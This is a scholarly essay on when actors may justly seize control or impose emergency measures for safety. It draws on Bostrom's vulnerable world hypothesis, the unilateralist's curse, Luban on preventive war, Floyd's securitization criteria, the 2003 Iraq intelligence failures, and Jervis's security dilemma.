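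Bostrom reaches his remedies by elimination. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting materials works against some weapons, but not against those made from something as common as glass. Changing people's motives would help little against easy nukes. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one such person may be enough. That leaves preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.

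Bostrom illustrates such policing with an imagined "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the collar cost about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom also predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A calculation of expected deaths supports that policy, since a 1 per cent chance of destroying a city of a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths.

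Global governance would be necessary too, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could expose everyone to a plague. But it would not have to be democratic, or even international. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory suffice if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

Bostrom also argues against waiting, because governments would need years to build a surveillance system but might have only days or hours between the discovery of an easily made weapon and its use. They could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands. He also concedes that despots could use surveillance to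 prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it against unpopular minorities, and that people might become afraid to say anything original. A world government, he adds, would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold, nobody elsewhere could show a better way to live.

Bostrom suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can see the recordings. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. AI developers often make a similar argument, that if they don't do it, someone worse will. Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for ubiquitous surveillance or a world government, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh that reason.

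Bostrom therefore says a good deal about p and p′ but deliberately leaves C and aA for others to weigh. Anyone who cites his paper as proof that we need a global surveillance state leaves out half of the calculation. His half is also disputed. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

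Milder measures are also available. Bostrom proposes that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home, and that laboratories handling dangerous organisms should check the backgrounds of their staff. He points out that these measures protect us from only some black balls, and perhaps only for a time. He is right, but an argument for total surveillance that depends on weapons nobody has yet imagined cannot show that milder measures would fail to stop those weapons. Against the dangers we can describe, such measures look more like the three locks than the barn.

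### Would cheap weapons require a monopoly?

Similar reasoning appears in a recent online dispute about artificial intelligence. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a writer called Felix expects advanced AI to make it possible to build cheap weapons that are practically impossible to defend against. An attacker would need only one weapon that worked, so defenders would have to prepare for all of them. Threats of retaliation can keep the peace among a few nuclear powers, but they would fail among thousands of actors, some of them irrational. Because training a powerful AI system gets cheaper every year, Felix concludes that some central authority must build one first and stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. He expects the United States and China to end up in that position.

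Felix thinks most people would probably be all right under such a monopoly. AI would make goods so cheap that a few mildly altruistic rulers could give everyone a very good life at little cost to themselves. If other rulers wanted to get rid of the powerless, the altruists could threaten them with the same weapons.

A commenter on the post disagrees with nearly all of this, arguing that many people's desire to dominate others is much stronger than their altruism. In the commenter's view, the masses became politically important when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and they will lose that importance if only their rulers have weapons worth fearing. North Korea's government can use its nuclear weapons to protect itself from foreigners, but its citizens have nothing comparable to protect them from the government. The commenter therefore thinks cheap offensive weapons would be good, and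 doubts that a small group could ever use them to defeat a powerful state rather than just harm it.

Felix and the commenter disagree mainly about a and A. Felix considers the harm of a monopoly small because people would be comfortable, but even he relies on armed altruists to keep them so, which suggests he does not expect good will to be enough. The commenter's history is more persuasive for rifles than for plagues. A peasant can point a rifle at the knight who oppresses him, but a plague he releases will kill other peasants too, and a terrorist does not have to defeat an army to kill millions of people.

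If such weapons are possible, somebody will need the power to keep them out of nearly everyone's hands. That doesn't mean the same body must control all advanced AI, or that it should answer to nobody. Felix himself would let the public use AI systems once the authority had removed their dangerous abilities. Several governments could share the power to inspect and forbid, although they would have to agree quickly in an emergency.

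### Why consequentialists may want a rule against it

So far the actor has decided each case by estimating the results. But if people estimate badly, they may get better results by following a rule that forbids them to act on their estimates. Rule consequentialists go further and hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, uses this approach to assess wars that states start to prevent a danger that is expected but not yet imminent. The argument for such a war is that a state's safety is worth protecting and that fighting now is better than fighting later on worse terms. Luban accepts that this may sometimes be true, but asks what would happen if most states usually followed a rule that allowed such wars.

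Luban thinks states that followed a rule permitting preventive war would fight far too many wars. He reports Henry Kissinger's warning, made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that turning prevention into a universal principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. The rule would also apply where judgement is weakest. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, decisions with very high stakes are seldom rational, and once a preventive war has begun, nobody can ever find out whether the threat was real. The rule would also create new threats. If my rival may attack me because of what I might do one day, he is a danger to me, and so I may attack him.

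These problems would arise even if every state acted in good faith. Luban adds that states could abuse the rule by exaggerating threats, but he gives this less weight, because the moral question is whether preventive war is permissible when states are honest. His argument applies to more than war, since Hobbes's right of nature is a general permission of the same kind and leaves everyone miserable.

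The obvious objection is that Britain and France might have prevented a much worse war by attacking Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Luban therefore allows a narrow exception for attacks on what he calls rogue states, which have a militaristic and violent ideology, a history of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. Such a state may be nearly certain to attack, even if not soon. He would let only the threatened country strike first, and only if it faces an armed attack, not just a loss of prosperity. Otherwise, he argues, Japan could have justified its attack on Pearl Harbor by its fear of losing access to raw materials.

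Luban also warns against adding up small risks over many years. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any given year, the chance that it will attack at some point passes 80 per cent after a little more than 15 years. A strategist could call that nearly certain, even though the rival probably has no intention of attacking in any one year. Luban thinks the case for war has to rest on evidence of the rival's actual policy and intentions, and that the possibility that a future government might change its mind is not enough.

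His prediction that a general permission would multiply wars is hard to test, and he admits that states have mostly gone to war when they thought it was in their interest, whatever the prevailing theory of just war. His exception is also disputable, because a frightened state will easily see its rival as a rogue. But his criteria rely on facts that other countries can check, such as what a government has publicly glorified and whom it has already attacked.

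### The unilateralist's curse

If any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone, the group can act too often even when all its members are altruistic and careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give an example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Twenty countries are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead.

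If each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly deciding to act (a different p from the chance of catastrophe), the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten actors and a 10 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The figure would be lower if the actors tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if they relied on the same reports. Still, in a town where ten well-meaning families could each seize the guns, one of them probably will, even when it is a bad idea. That family is likely to be the one that most overestimates the danger or its own virtue.

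The problem is worse when the other nine cannot reverse the act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that they could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not.

They propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The actors might begin by sharing their evidence. If they still disagree, each can estimate the plan's value assuming that everyone else able to carry it out has decided against it. In a simple model, where plans are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the plan's value is above zero. With four actors, the estimate should be at least one standard deviation above zero. Actors who cannot do such calculations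 could hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would turn out.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that if three actors can carry out a plan that affects millions, a vote among the three seems too narrow. The vote may also be biased, since people who thought the plan was bad may have chosen for that reason not to acquire the ability to carry it out. A vote among the families strong enough to seize the guns would leave out everyone else who would lose theirs. Requiring unanimous consent is not a good solution either, because any one actor who misjudged a good plan could block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

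The principle also seems to condemn some people we admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasises their concession that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that people in the past were perhaps too deferential for other reasons, so the curse offset some of their timidity.

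Ellsberg's example does little to justify seizing control. He gave people information but gained no power over them, and they remained free to decide that he was wrong.

### Williams's objections

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that consequentialism misdescribes responsibility. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973) he attacked what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. In one example, a traveller named Jim comes across a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot, but who will let the other nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. In another, an unemployed chemist named George can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he detests. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do it more enthusiastically.

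A utilitarian (a consequentialist who judges results by people's welfare) will say that Jim should obviously shoot and George should obviously take the job. Williams agreed that Jim should probably shoot but denied that this was obvious, and he thought George could rightly refuse. In both cases utilitarians treat it as unimportant who would do the killing or build the weapons, so other people's plans decide what Jim and George must do, whatever they have built their own lives around.

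Negative responsibility comes close to requiring a powerful actor to take control. The actor is to blame for any harm it could have prevented but didn't, so its responsibility grows with its power and extends to every danger in the world. On this view, if the Harts could have stopped the feud and did not, they are as guilty as the clans who did the shooting.

Consequentialists reply, as realists do, that someone who refuses to act may be putting his own conscience ahead of other people's welfare. If Jim keeps his integrity by refusing to shoot, nineteen villagers die whom he could have saved. We also blame powerful actors for harm they allow, as when a government lets an epidemic spread because it would rather not interfere. But negative responsibility can also count against taking control, because an actor that must answer for whatever it fails to prevent must also answer for abuses by its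 own guards and successors, if it could have prevented them by never taking power.

These are good replies, but they do not fully answer the objection. Most people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and the rule for comparing control with the danger does not account for this. Suppose harm that the Harts or their heirs do counts twice as much as harm they fail to prevent. The harm from the barn then counts as 10 instead of 5, and its net gain of 1 becomes a net loss of 4. The three locks still have a net gain of 2.2. Someone who shares Williams's view can therefore accept some control to prevent a catastrophe, but would need a much larger benefit to accept the barn.

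Williams also objected to "Government House utilitarianism," his name for an arrangement in which an enlightened few calculate consequences while everyone else lives by simpler rules that the few find it useful to teach them. The name refers to the residences of British colonial governors. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had accepted something like this in *The Methods of Ethics*, where he allowed that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. Williams thought this showed contempt for the people who weren't told.

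The objection casts doubt on the restraints that consequentialists place on themselves. Suppose a ruler sees that the world is better off if everyone believes that nobody may seize power for the sake of safety. He can teach his subjects that rule and still break it when he calculates that doing so would do more good, provided nobody finds out.

Some consequentialists accept the conclusion. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in 2010, arguing that if secrecy would produce the best results, a consequentialist should favour it, however uncomfortable that is. Robert Goodin gave a different defence in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He thinks utilitarianism suits officials better than private individuals, because officials decide for large numbers of people they do not know. Officials therefore need general policies, and people can plan their lives around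 these policies only if they know them.

Secrecy also has bad results. A ruler who hides his reasons loses the critics who might have shown him that he overstated the danger or missed a milder alternative. This makes him more likely to make mistakes and not discover them, so he should raise his estimate of *a*. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to be open in almost every case.

But a ruler cannot always explain his reasons safely. In Bostrom's story of easy nukes, the government would have to close physics departments without saying why, since the explanation would tell people how to make the bomb. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published how the hydrogen bomb worked because they believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use the episode to illustrate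 the unilateralist's curse, since the governments that knew the secret had all chosen to keep it. The staff had a reasonable complaint about Government House, but publishing the secret may have helped other countries build the bomb.

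## Establishing that the threat is real

A ruler who keeps his reasons secret asks people to believe in a danger they cannot examine. Even when he speaks openly, most of them must take much of what he says on trust because they have never seen the enemy's arsenal. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde studied how people come to accept such claims in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their securitization theory describes what happens when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify measures outside normal politics.

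### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The theory has four main parts: a speaker, something the speaker says is in danger (the "referent object"), an audience, and exceptional measures. Suppose the eldest Hart tells a town meeting that the feud will destroy the town unless his family searches every house for guns tonight. Hart is the speaker, the town is the referent object, his neighbours are the audience, and the searches are the exceptional measures. If his neighbours laugh at him, he has only tried to securitize the feud. He succeeds if they accept that the danger excuses him from the usual rules, such as not entering a house uninvited.

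Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde compare calling something a security issue to making a promise or naming a ship, because the speaker does something by saying it. Hart's speech is a bid for power as well as a report about a feud. Rataj (2022) emphasises in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory* that they wanted to know how a group comes to respond to something as a threat, and left aside whether it really is one. They would describe Hart's speech the same way whether the clans were loading their rifles or had made peace ten years ago.

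They were nevertheless wary of security talk in general. They regarded securitization as a failure to deal with an issue through normal politics, since a speaker who insists on immediate action implies that there is no time for debate. Wæver thought that any securitization, even of a real danger, would narrow people's choices and give more power to a small elite.

Wæver was arguing partly against well-meaning colleagues who, in the 1990s, wanted governments to treat poverty, environmental damage and gender inequality as security issues. According to *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), he objected that the word "security" carried habits from the Cold War, when it meant a contest between "us" and "them", and that his colleagues had not considered how those habits would affect the politics of other problems.

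In *The ethics of securitisation* (2021), an interview with Mitja Sardoč, the University of Birmingham security scholar Rita Floyd recalls that as a student she thought environmental security was an "unmitigated good". Her doctoral research changed her mind. When the Clinton administration made the environment a security issue, the main result was that the Department of Defense cleaned up its own toxic bases. When the next administration dropped the idea, the issue largely disappeared from the government's agenda instead of returning to ordinary politics. Floyd began to look for a way to tell good securitizations from bad ones.

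### Floyd's criteria

Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), borrows her method from just war theory, the attempt to say when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. War and securitization both involve measures most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, so she thinks similar limits should apply. She gives five criteria for starting a securitization and restates them in *Symposium introduction*, a later summary of the theory.

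Floyd requires an objective existential threat. A threat is existential if it is sufficiently likely to destroy people, a political or social order, a species or an ecosystem, or to take away their essential character. It is objective if it exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. She holds that no other criterion can be satisfied unless this one is.

Whatever is in danger must also be worth defending. Human beings always qualify, but a state qualifies only if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders. Athens ruled its empire by terror, so Floyd would not accept the empire's survival as a reason for emergency measures.

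The actor must have the right intention, meaning that it sincerely aims to protect what it says it is protecting. The measures must also be proportionate, meaning that their expected good exceeds their expected harm. Only protection from the threat counts as a good here. A government that confines a city to stop a plague cannot count a fall in burglary as a benefit, though most consequentialists would.

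Finally, securitization must have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives. In the same symposium, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected that this requirement would condemn the American slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had no reasonable hope of success. Floyd answered that the requirement is relative, so a measure with little chance of success can meet it if every less harmful option has even less. This is a good answer about the uprisings, but it would also let a frightened government go ahead with a plan that will probably fail, unless the plan is disproportionate.

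Floyd's criteria cover most of the five premises of the security argument but leave out fitness. Just war theorists usually require a legitimate authority, and Law & Liberty's *Security's Mission Creep*, a review of her later book, points out the omission. Floyd wants her theory to cover actors other than states, though she lets groups within a state act only when the state has manifestly failed to deal with the threat or is itself the threat. She also thinks that requiring a worthy object and a sincere intention already excludes self-serving actors. But a family could sincerely set out to protect a worthy town and still be unfit to hold its guns because the heir is violent.

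Once the measures begin, Floyd requires that they aim only at the threat, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. She claims that torture is sometimes permissible even within these limits, as McDonald notes in a 2020 review of *The Morality of Security*. When the threat has passed, the actor must end the measures at once, preferably with a public announcement, and try to repair the damage to keep the emergency from returning. An actor whose securitization was unjust from the start must end it immediately.

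However, the actor may continue until any "related new" existential threats have also passed. The Harts might therefore keep the guns because they feared the neighbours they had disarmed, if they could show that those neighbours endangered lives.

Other measures last because nobody treats them as temporary. The law professor Fiona de Londras points out that seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. States made these changes permanent, and the UN has always renewed the mandates of the offices it created to oversee them. Floyd concedes that her theory does not cover such cases because it deals only with exceptional measures.

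In her 2019 book, Floyd asks when an actor may securitize, and in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* (2024) she asks when it must. An actor may securitize if the evidence suggests beforehand that securitization would work best. It has a duty to do so only as a last resort, after it has tried plausible milder measures at least once and they have failed. Floyd argues that until then, the actor's freedom to choose a response has moral value, and a forecast is too uncertain to override it. She makes an exception where the evidence is already sufficient, as when missiles are on their way and it is too late for diplomacy. Even then, the duty can lapse if it would demand too much of the actor.

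For an actor that wants power, the permission matters more than the duty. Floyd lets such an actor skip milder measures if the evidence suggests they would do worse, and the actor itself usually gathers and interprets that evidence. She says we learn whether an alternative works mainly by trying it, which seems an equally good reason to try alternatives before taking control, whenever there is time.

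### Words, deeds and capabilities

Floyd distinguishes three kinds of threat in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, a chapter of the 2019 book. People intend some threats, such as an armed attack, cause others unintentionally, such as climate change, and play no part in the rest, such as a tsunami. An intended threat is the hardest to verify because it depends on what someone else is planning.

According to Rataj, Floyd counts an adversary as a threat only if it has both the intention and the capability to do harm. To judge intention, she compares what the adversary says with what it does. Since governments often bluff, she also looks at their capability, including soldiers, weapons, military budget and capacity to mobilise. Al-Qaeda's relevant capability was its supply of suicide bombers. Floyd concludes that the group posed an existential threat to individuals in the West as long as it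 could recruit them.

This sets a low bar, because a single murderer is an existential threat to his victim. Nearly any violent group could pass the test, and only the other criteria would limit the response. In her interview, Floyd mentions the critics' point that car crashes kill far more Americans every year than the 2001 attacks did.

Rataj objects that outsiders can rarely measure a state's weapons without its cooperation, and that loyalty and morale are even harder to assess. A state may also arm itself out of fear, so its actions do not prove what it intends. She asks how much certainty is enough, and who should judge.

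Floyd accepts that nobody can be certain a threat is real. She expects actors to follow the evidence, and excuses those whose evidence was good but misleading, as it was for the Harts with their forged letter. She gives no one the authority to decide whether the evidence was good enough. She hopes instead that journalists and citizens will use her criteria to hold leaders to account, as she thinks the public used just war theory over the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That accountability was limited, since American voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004 and British voters re-elected Tony Blair in 2005. She also suggests that courts might one day enforce such principles.

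McDonald expects many of his colleagues to object to the word "objective", because the founders of securitization theory set out to explain how people give security its meaning. Floyd replies that scholars can study how people construct threats without denying that some threats are real. If no threats were real, nothing could justify emergency measures. Critics of false alarms would also lose their best argument. An official who thinks immigrants are dangerous is unlikely to change his policy because it hurts them, but he might if someone showed him that they pose no threat.

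Future threats are harder to assess. In the interview, Floyd says there must be a current threat, but she also thinks it may be right to securitize climate change now to avoid harsher measures later. Paul Roe, another contributor to the symposium, distinguishes threats from risks. A threat has a known source, which a government can try to eliminate. A risk may come from someone nobody has identified, so a government can only make the harm less likely, as householders do with fences and burglar alarms.

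The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in an emergency will stop to weigh evidence and moral criteria. Floyd answers that they often have more time than they claim. In Britain, for example, the lockdown took legal effect two weeks after Boris Johnson first asked people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home.

McDonald also argues that an actor's motives are difficult to establish. But outsiders may not need to know them. If there is no threat, the measures are wrong however sincere the actor was, and sincerity can at most excuse the actor. Motives determine whether the measures were justified only if the measures meet all the other criteria.

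### Speaking for humanity

Some speakers say the whole human race is in danger. In 2020 the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed that governments pursue "existential security", a policy that would adapt the logic of national security to threats to human survival. Hobson and Corry ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

Some writers worry about who gets to define humanity and choose the means of protecting it. A powerful state could pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and people have already committed much violence in humanity's name. Floyd requires that the thing in danger be worth defending. Humanity easily meets that requirement, so it excludes nobody who claims to speak for humanity. A government that says it is protecting its own citizens may at least have to convince them, but humanity has no assembly in which it could reject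 such a claim.

Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as if they were threats. Conditions that might make some future harm possible are everywhere, so a policy of protecting people from all of them could spread into every part of life. They consider Bostrom's argument for worldwide surveillance the most dramatic example so far.

Claims about a threat could serve the powerful, but that does not make any particular claim false. An asteroid heading for Earth would endanger everyone, even if the government that announced it was self-serving. Still, a government that claims to act for humanity should be able to convince people in countries that gain nothing from its power that the threat is real.

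### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney had said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, had weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological or nuclear). A month later Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote in the foreword to a government dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. In October President Bush warned that final proof could come in the form of a mushroom cloud.

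Roe notes that the two governments argued that Iraq's future weapons would endanger its neighbours and others, which was a claim about a threat, and that the weapons might reach terrorists, which was a claim about a risk.

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. But the State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme. The CIA believed that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy doubted it. The agencies also had low confidence in their judgement of whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda. The CIA told the Senate that he seemed unlikely to launch a terrorist attack on the United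 States unless he believed he could no longer deter an American invasion, which implied that an invasion meant to prevent such an attack might provoke one.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from some old munitions. Saddam wanted to restart his programmes once UN sanctions ended, and had been ambiguous about his arsenal partly to deter Iran.

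Comparing Saddam's words with his deeds would have misled an honest investigator. He had invaded Iran and Kuwait, gassed Kurdish civilians, and deceived UN inspectors for years. When his government declared in December 2002 that it had no forbidden weapons, people who knew this record naturally thought it was lying again, but its main claim was true.

Only a check of Iraq's capabilities could have shown this, and UN inspectors had returned the month before. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for the other weapons, said he needed months to finish, but the invasion began within two weeks.

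The case for invading Iraq in 2003 failed Floyd's first criterion, because there was no objective existential threat. The case was weak even on the evidence available at the time. A state can have chemical weapons without being able to destroy another state, and Iraq's army had never recovered from its defeat in 1991. Luban's exception for rogue states would not have covered the invasion either, because Iraq had the violent history he requires but not the growing ability to threaten others.

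The war also failed the comparison with less harmful alternatives. A British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarming Iraq, and that war was not a last resort. Floyd permits action before the last resort, but only with evidence that milder measures are less likely to work, and the inspections were making progress. Some defenders of the war later pointed out that it had removed a cruel dictator, but under Floyd's rule this benefit cannot count towards proportionality because it was not the protection the two governments had said they needed.

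The belief that Saddam probably had some weapons was an honest error. An American presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons. But it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements, although the agencies had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the right answer.

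It was reckless to say that there was no doubt. Cheney said so before the October estimate, which the agencies wrote only because senators asked for it. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the estimate's key judgements overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. Lord Butler's review found the same year that the British government's dossier had gone to the outer limits of the intelligence and left out warnings about how weak that intelligence was. In 2008 the Senate committee reported that the intelligence contradicted statements by Bush and Cheney suggesting that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists.

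Scholars call this threat inflation. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Chaim Kaufmann, in a 2004 article on how the Bush administration sold the Iraq war, lists signs of it that people can look for before they know who was right. One is a series of worst-case claims about largely unrelated matters, such as uranium and links to terrorists, since unbiased mistakes would sometimes make the danger look smaller. This sign isn't conclusive, because a single wrong belief about Saddam could have distorted all these judgements. Another is accepting weak evidence of danger while demanding much stronger evidence against it. People may also reason in a circle, taking Saddam's hostility as proof that he has weapons and his weapons as proof that he is hostile.

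Honest people also change their estimates when they get new evidence. Suppose an analyst in late 2002 was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had stockpiles, and thought inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of missing any that existed. When the inspectors found nothing, he should have lowered his estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.10), or about 64 per cent. He would still have wrongly believed that the stockpiles probably existed, but he would have had a good reason to let the inspectors continue. An analyst who was certain at the start would have stayed at 100 per cent and concluded that the inspectors found nothing because Saddam had hidden the weapons well.

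## How one actor's precautions endanger others

An actor can be honest about a threat, check the evidence carefully, and still help to create the danger it fears. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, published a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. He argued that groups with no authority above them fear being attacked or dominated, so they gather power to protect themselves. This makes other groups less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn. Hobbes's frightened man could truthfully say that he had dangerous neighbours, but according to Herz, his own precautions may have helped to make them dangerous.

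### How a precaution seems to confirm the fear behind it

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how one state's precautions can endanger others even when all of them would be content to keep what they have. A government cannot be sure what its neighbour wants. Even if it trusts the neighbour's present leaders, it does not know who will replace them, so it takes precautions. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but few of a state's precautions are so harmless. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

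A state can see what a rival's warships can do, but it has to guess what they are for. Before the First World War, the Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet, and they built a powerful fleet of their own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were right that Germany built its fleet against them, but that they often overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

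Each side's fear now seems to have been correct all along. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, whether only countries planning aggression needed to fear the NATO treaty, just as only burglars need to fear a law against burglary. Acheson, who had already quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when no man pursues, agreed. By this reasoning, no Soviet protest could be evidence of Soviet fear. Kaufmann lists such circular reasoning among the signs of threat inflation.

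States also try to make themselves safe by controlling what lies beyond their borders. Jervis describes how Metternich, the Austrian statesman, justified his wish to supervise the governments of Italy. He argued that every state is sovereign at home, but that a false step there may disturb a neighbour, which is a kind of interference. Great powers therefore had a duty to supervise small ones, in the name of independence. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that foreign revolutions would spread to its own subjects. Britain, a stable island, had much less to fear and rejected the doctrine. Metternich's fear was probably sincere, but that would not have made supervision much easier for Italians to accept.

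Control of this kind also tends to grow. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so the generals told him of another area they had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further away from India.

### Four situations

According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma at a given time depends on two variables. The first is whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it. The second is whether anyone can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence.

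| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell them apart | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A dilemma, but peaceful states can often all be safe |
| Anyone can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

When defence has the advantage, a state that builds up its forces gains more safety than its neighbours lose. They can make up the loss by adding fewer forces than it did, so the arms race dies down. If attack has the advantage instead, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state may strike first.

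Jervis thinks that most periods of history resemble the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because its leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. If they had known how strong the defence was, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

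Nuclear weapons can reverse the usual meanings of attack and defence. A state that could shield its cities from retaliation, for example, could start a war more safely. When Jervis wrote, missiles on submarines were a fairly good defensive weapon because they could retaliate against cities but were of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without threatening the other's. Jervis concedes that nobody can sort navies or tactical aircraft into offensive and defensive weapons in this way.

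When others can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, an actor's choice between them is evidence of its motives. If a wall would keep it safe and it builds a siege tower instead, others have reason to suspect that it plans to attack. When the two kinds of force look the same, a frightened state will buy the same weapons as a greedy one, so others can't infer its motives from what it buys.

### When firmness helps and when it hurts

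A state whose rival is arming can stand firm or make concessions, and either may lead to disaster. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout on an earlier book by Jervis, describes how each can fail. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, and its rival takes them for weakness and demands more. When the state finally means its warnings, the rival does not believe them and goes too far.

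The Anglo-German naval race is a common example of a spiral, and the appeasement of Hitler is the usual example of failed deterrence. Jervis connects the two by noting that British leaders were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War.

According to the handout, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is the aggressor, because it will assume that you know this too and will read any concession as fear. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when it would gain resources that help it take more. But concessions don't always fail. Treisman (2004) argues that selective appeasement seems to have slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain sped up its decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses.

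The advice is hard to follow because it depends on knowing what the rival wants. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, writes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was on the attack when he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 depends on how far back one traces his reasons. He did it partly to pressure the Americans in West Berlin, which looks like aggression, but he wanted to do that largely to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks like defence.

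Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion if they could be safe, but neither can offer anything that would make the other feel safe. If each of two states feels secure only with a larger army than the other's, they cannot both be satisfied. Although such a state's fear is real, its neighbours would find conciliating it as useless as appeasing an aggressor. Jervis notes that when outsiders think a state's security demands are unreasonable, they then argue about whether the demands were sincere or were rationalisations for expansion.

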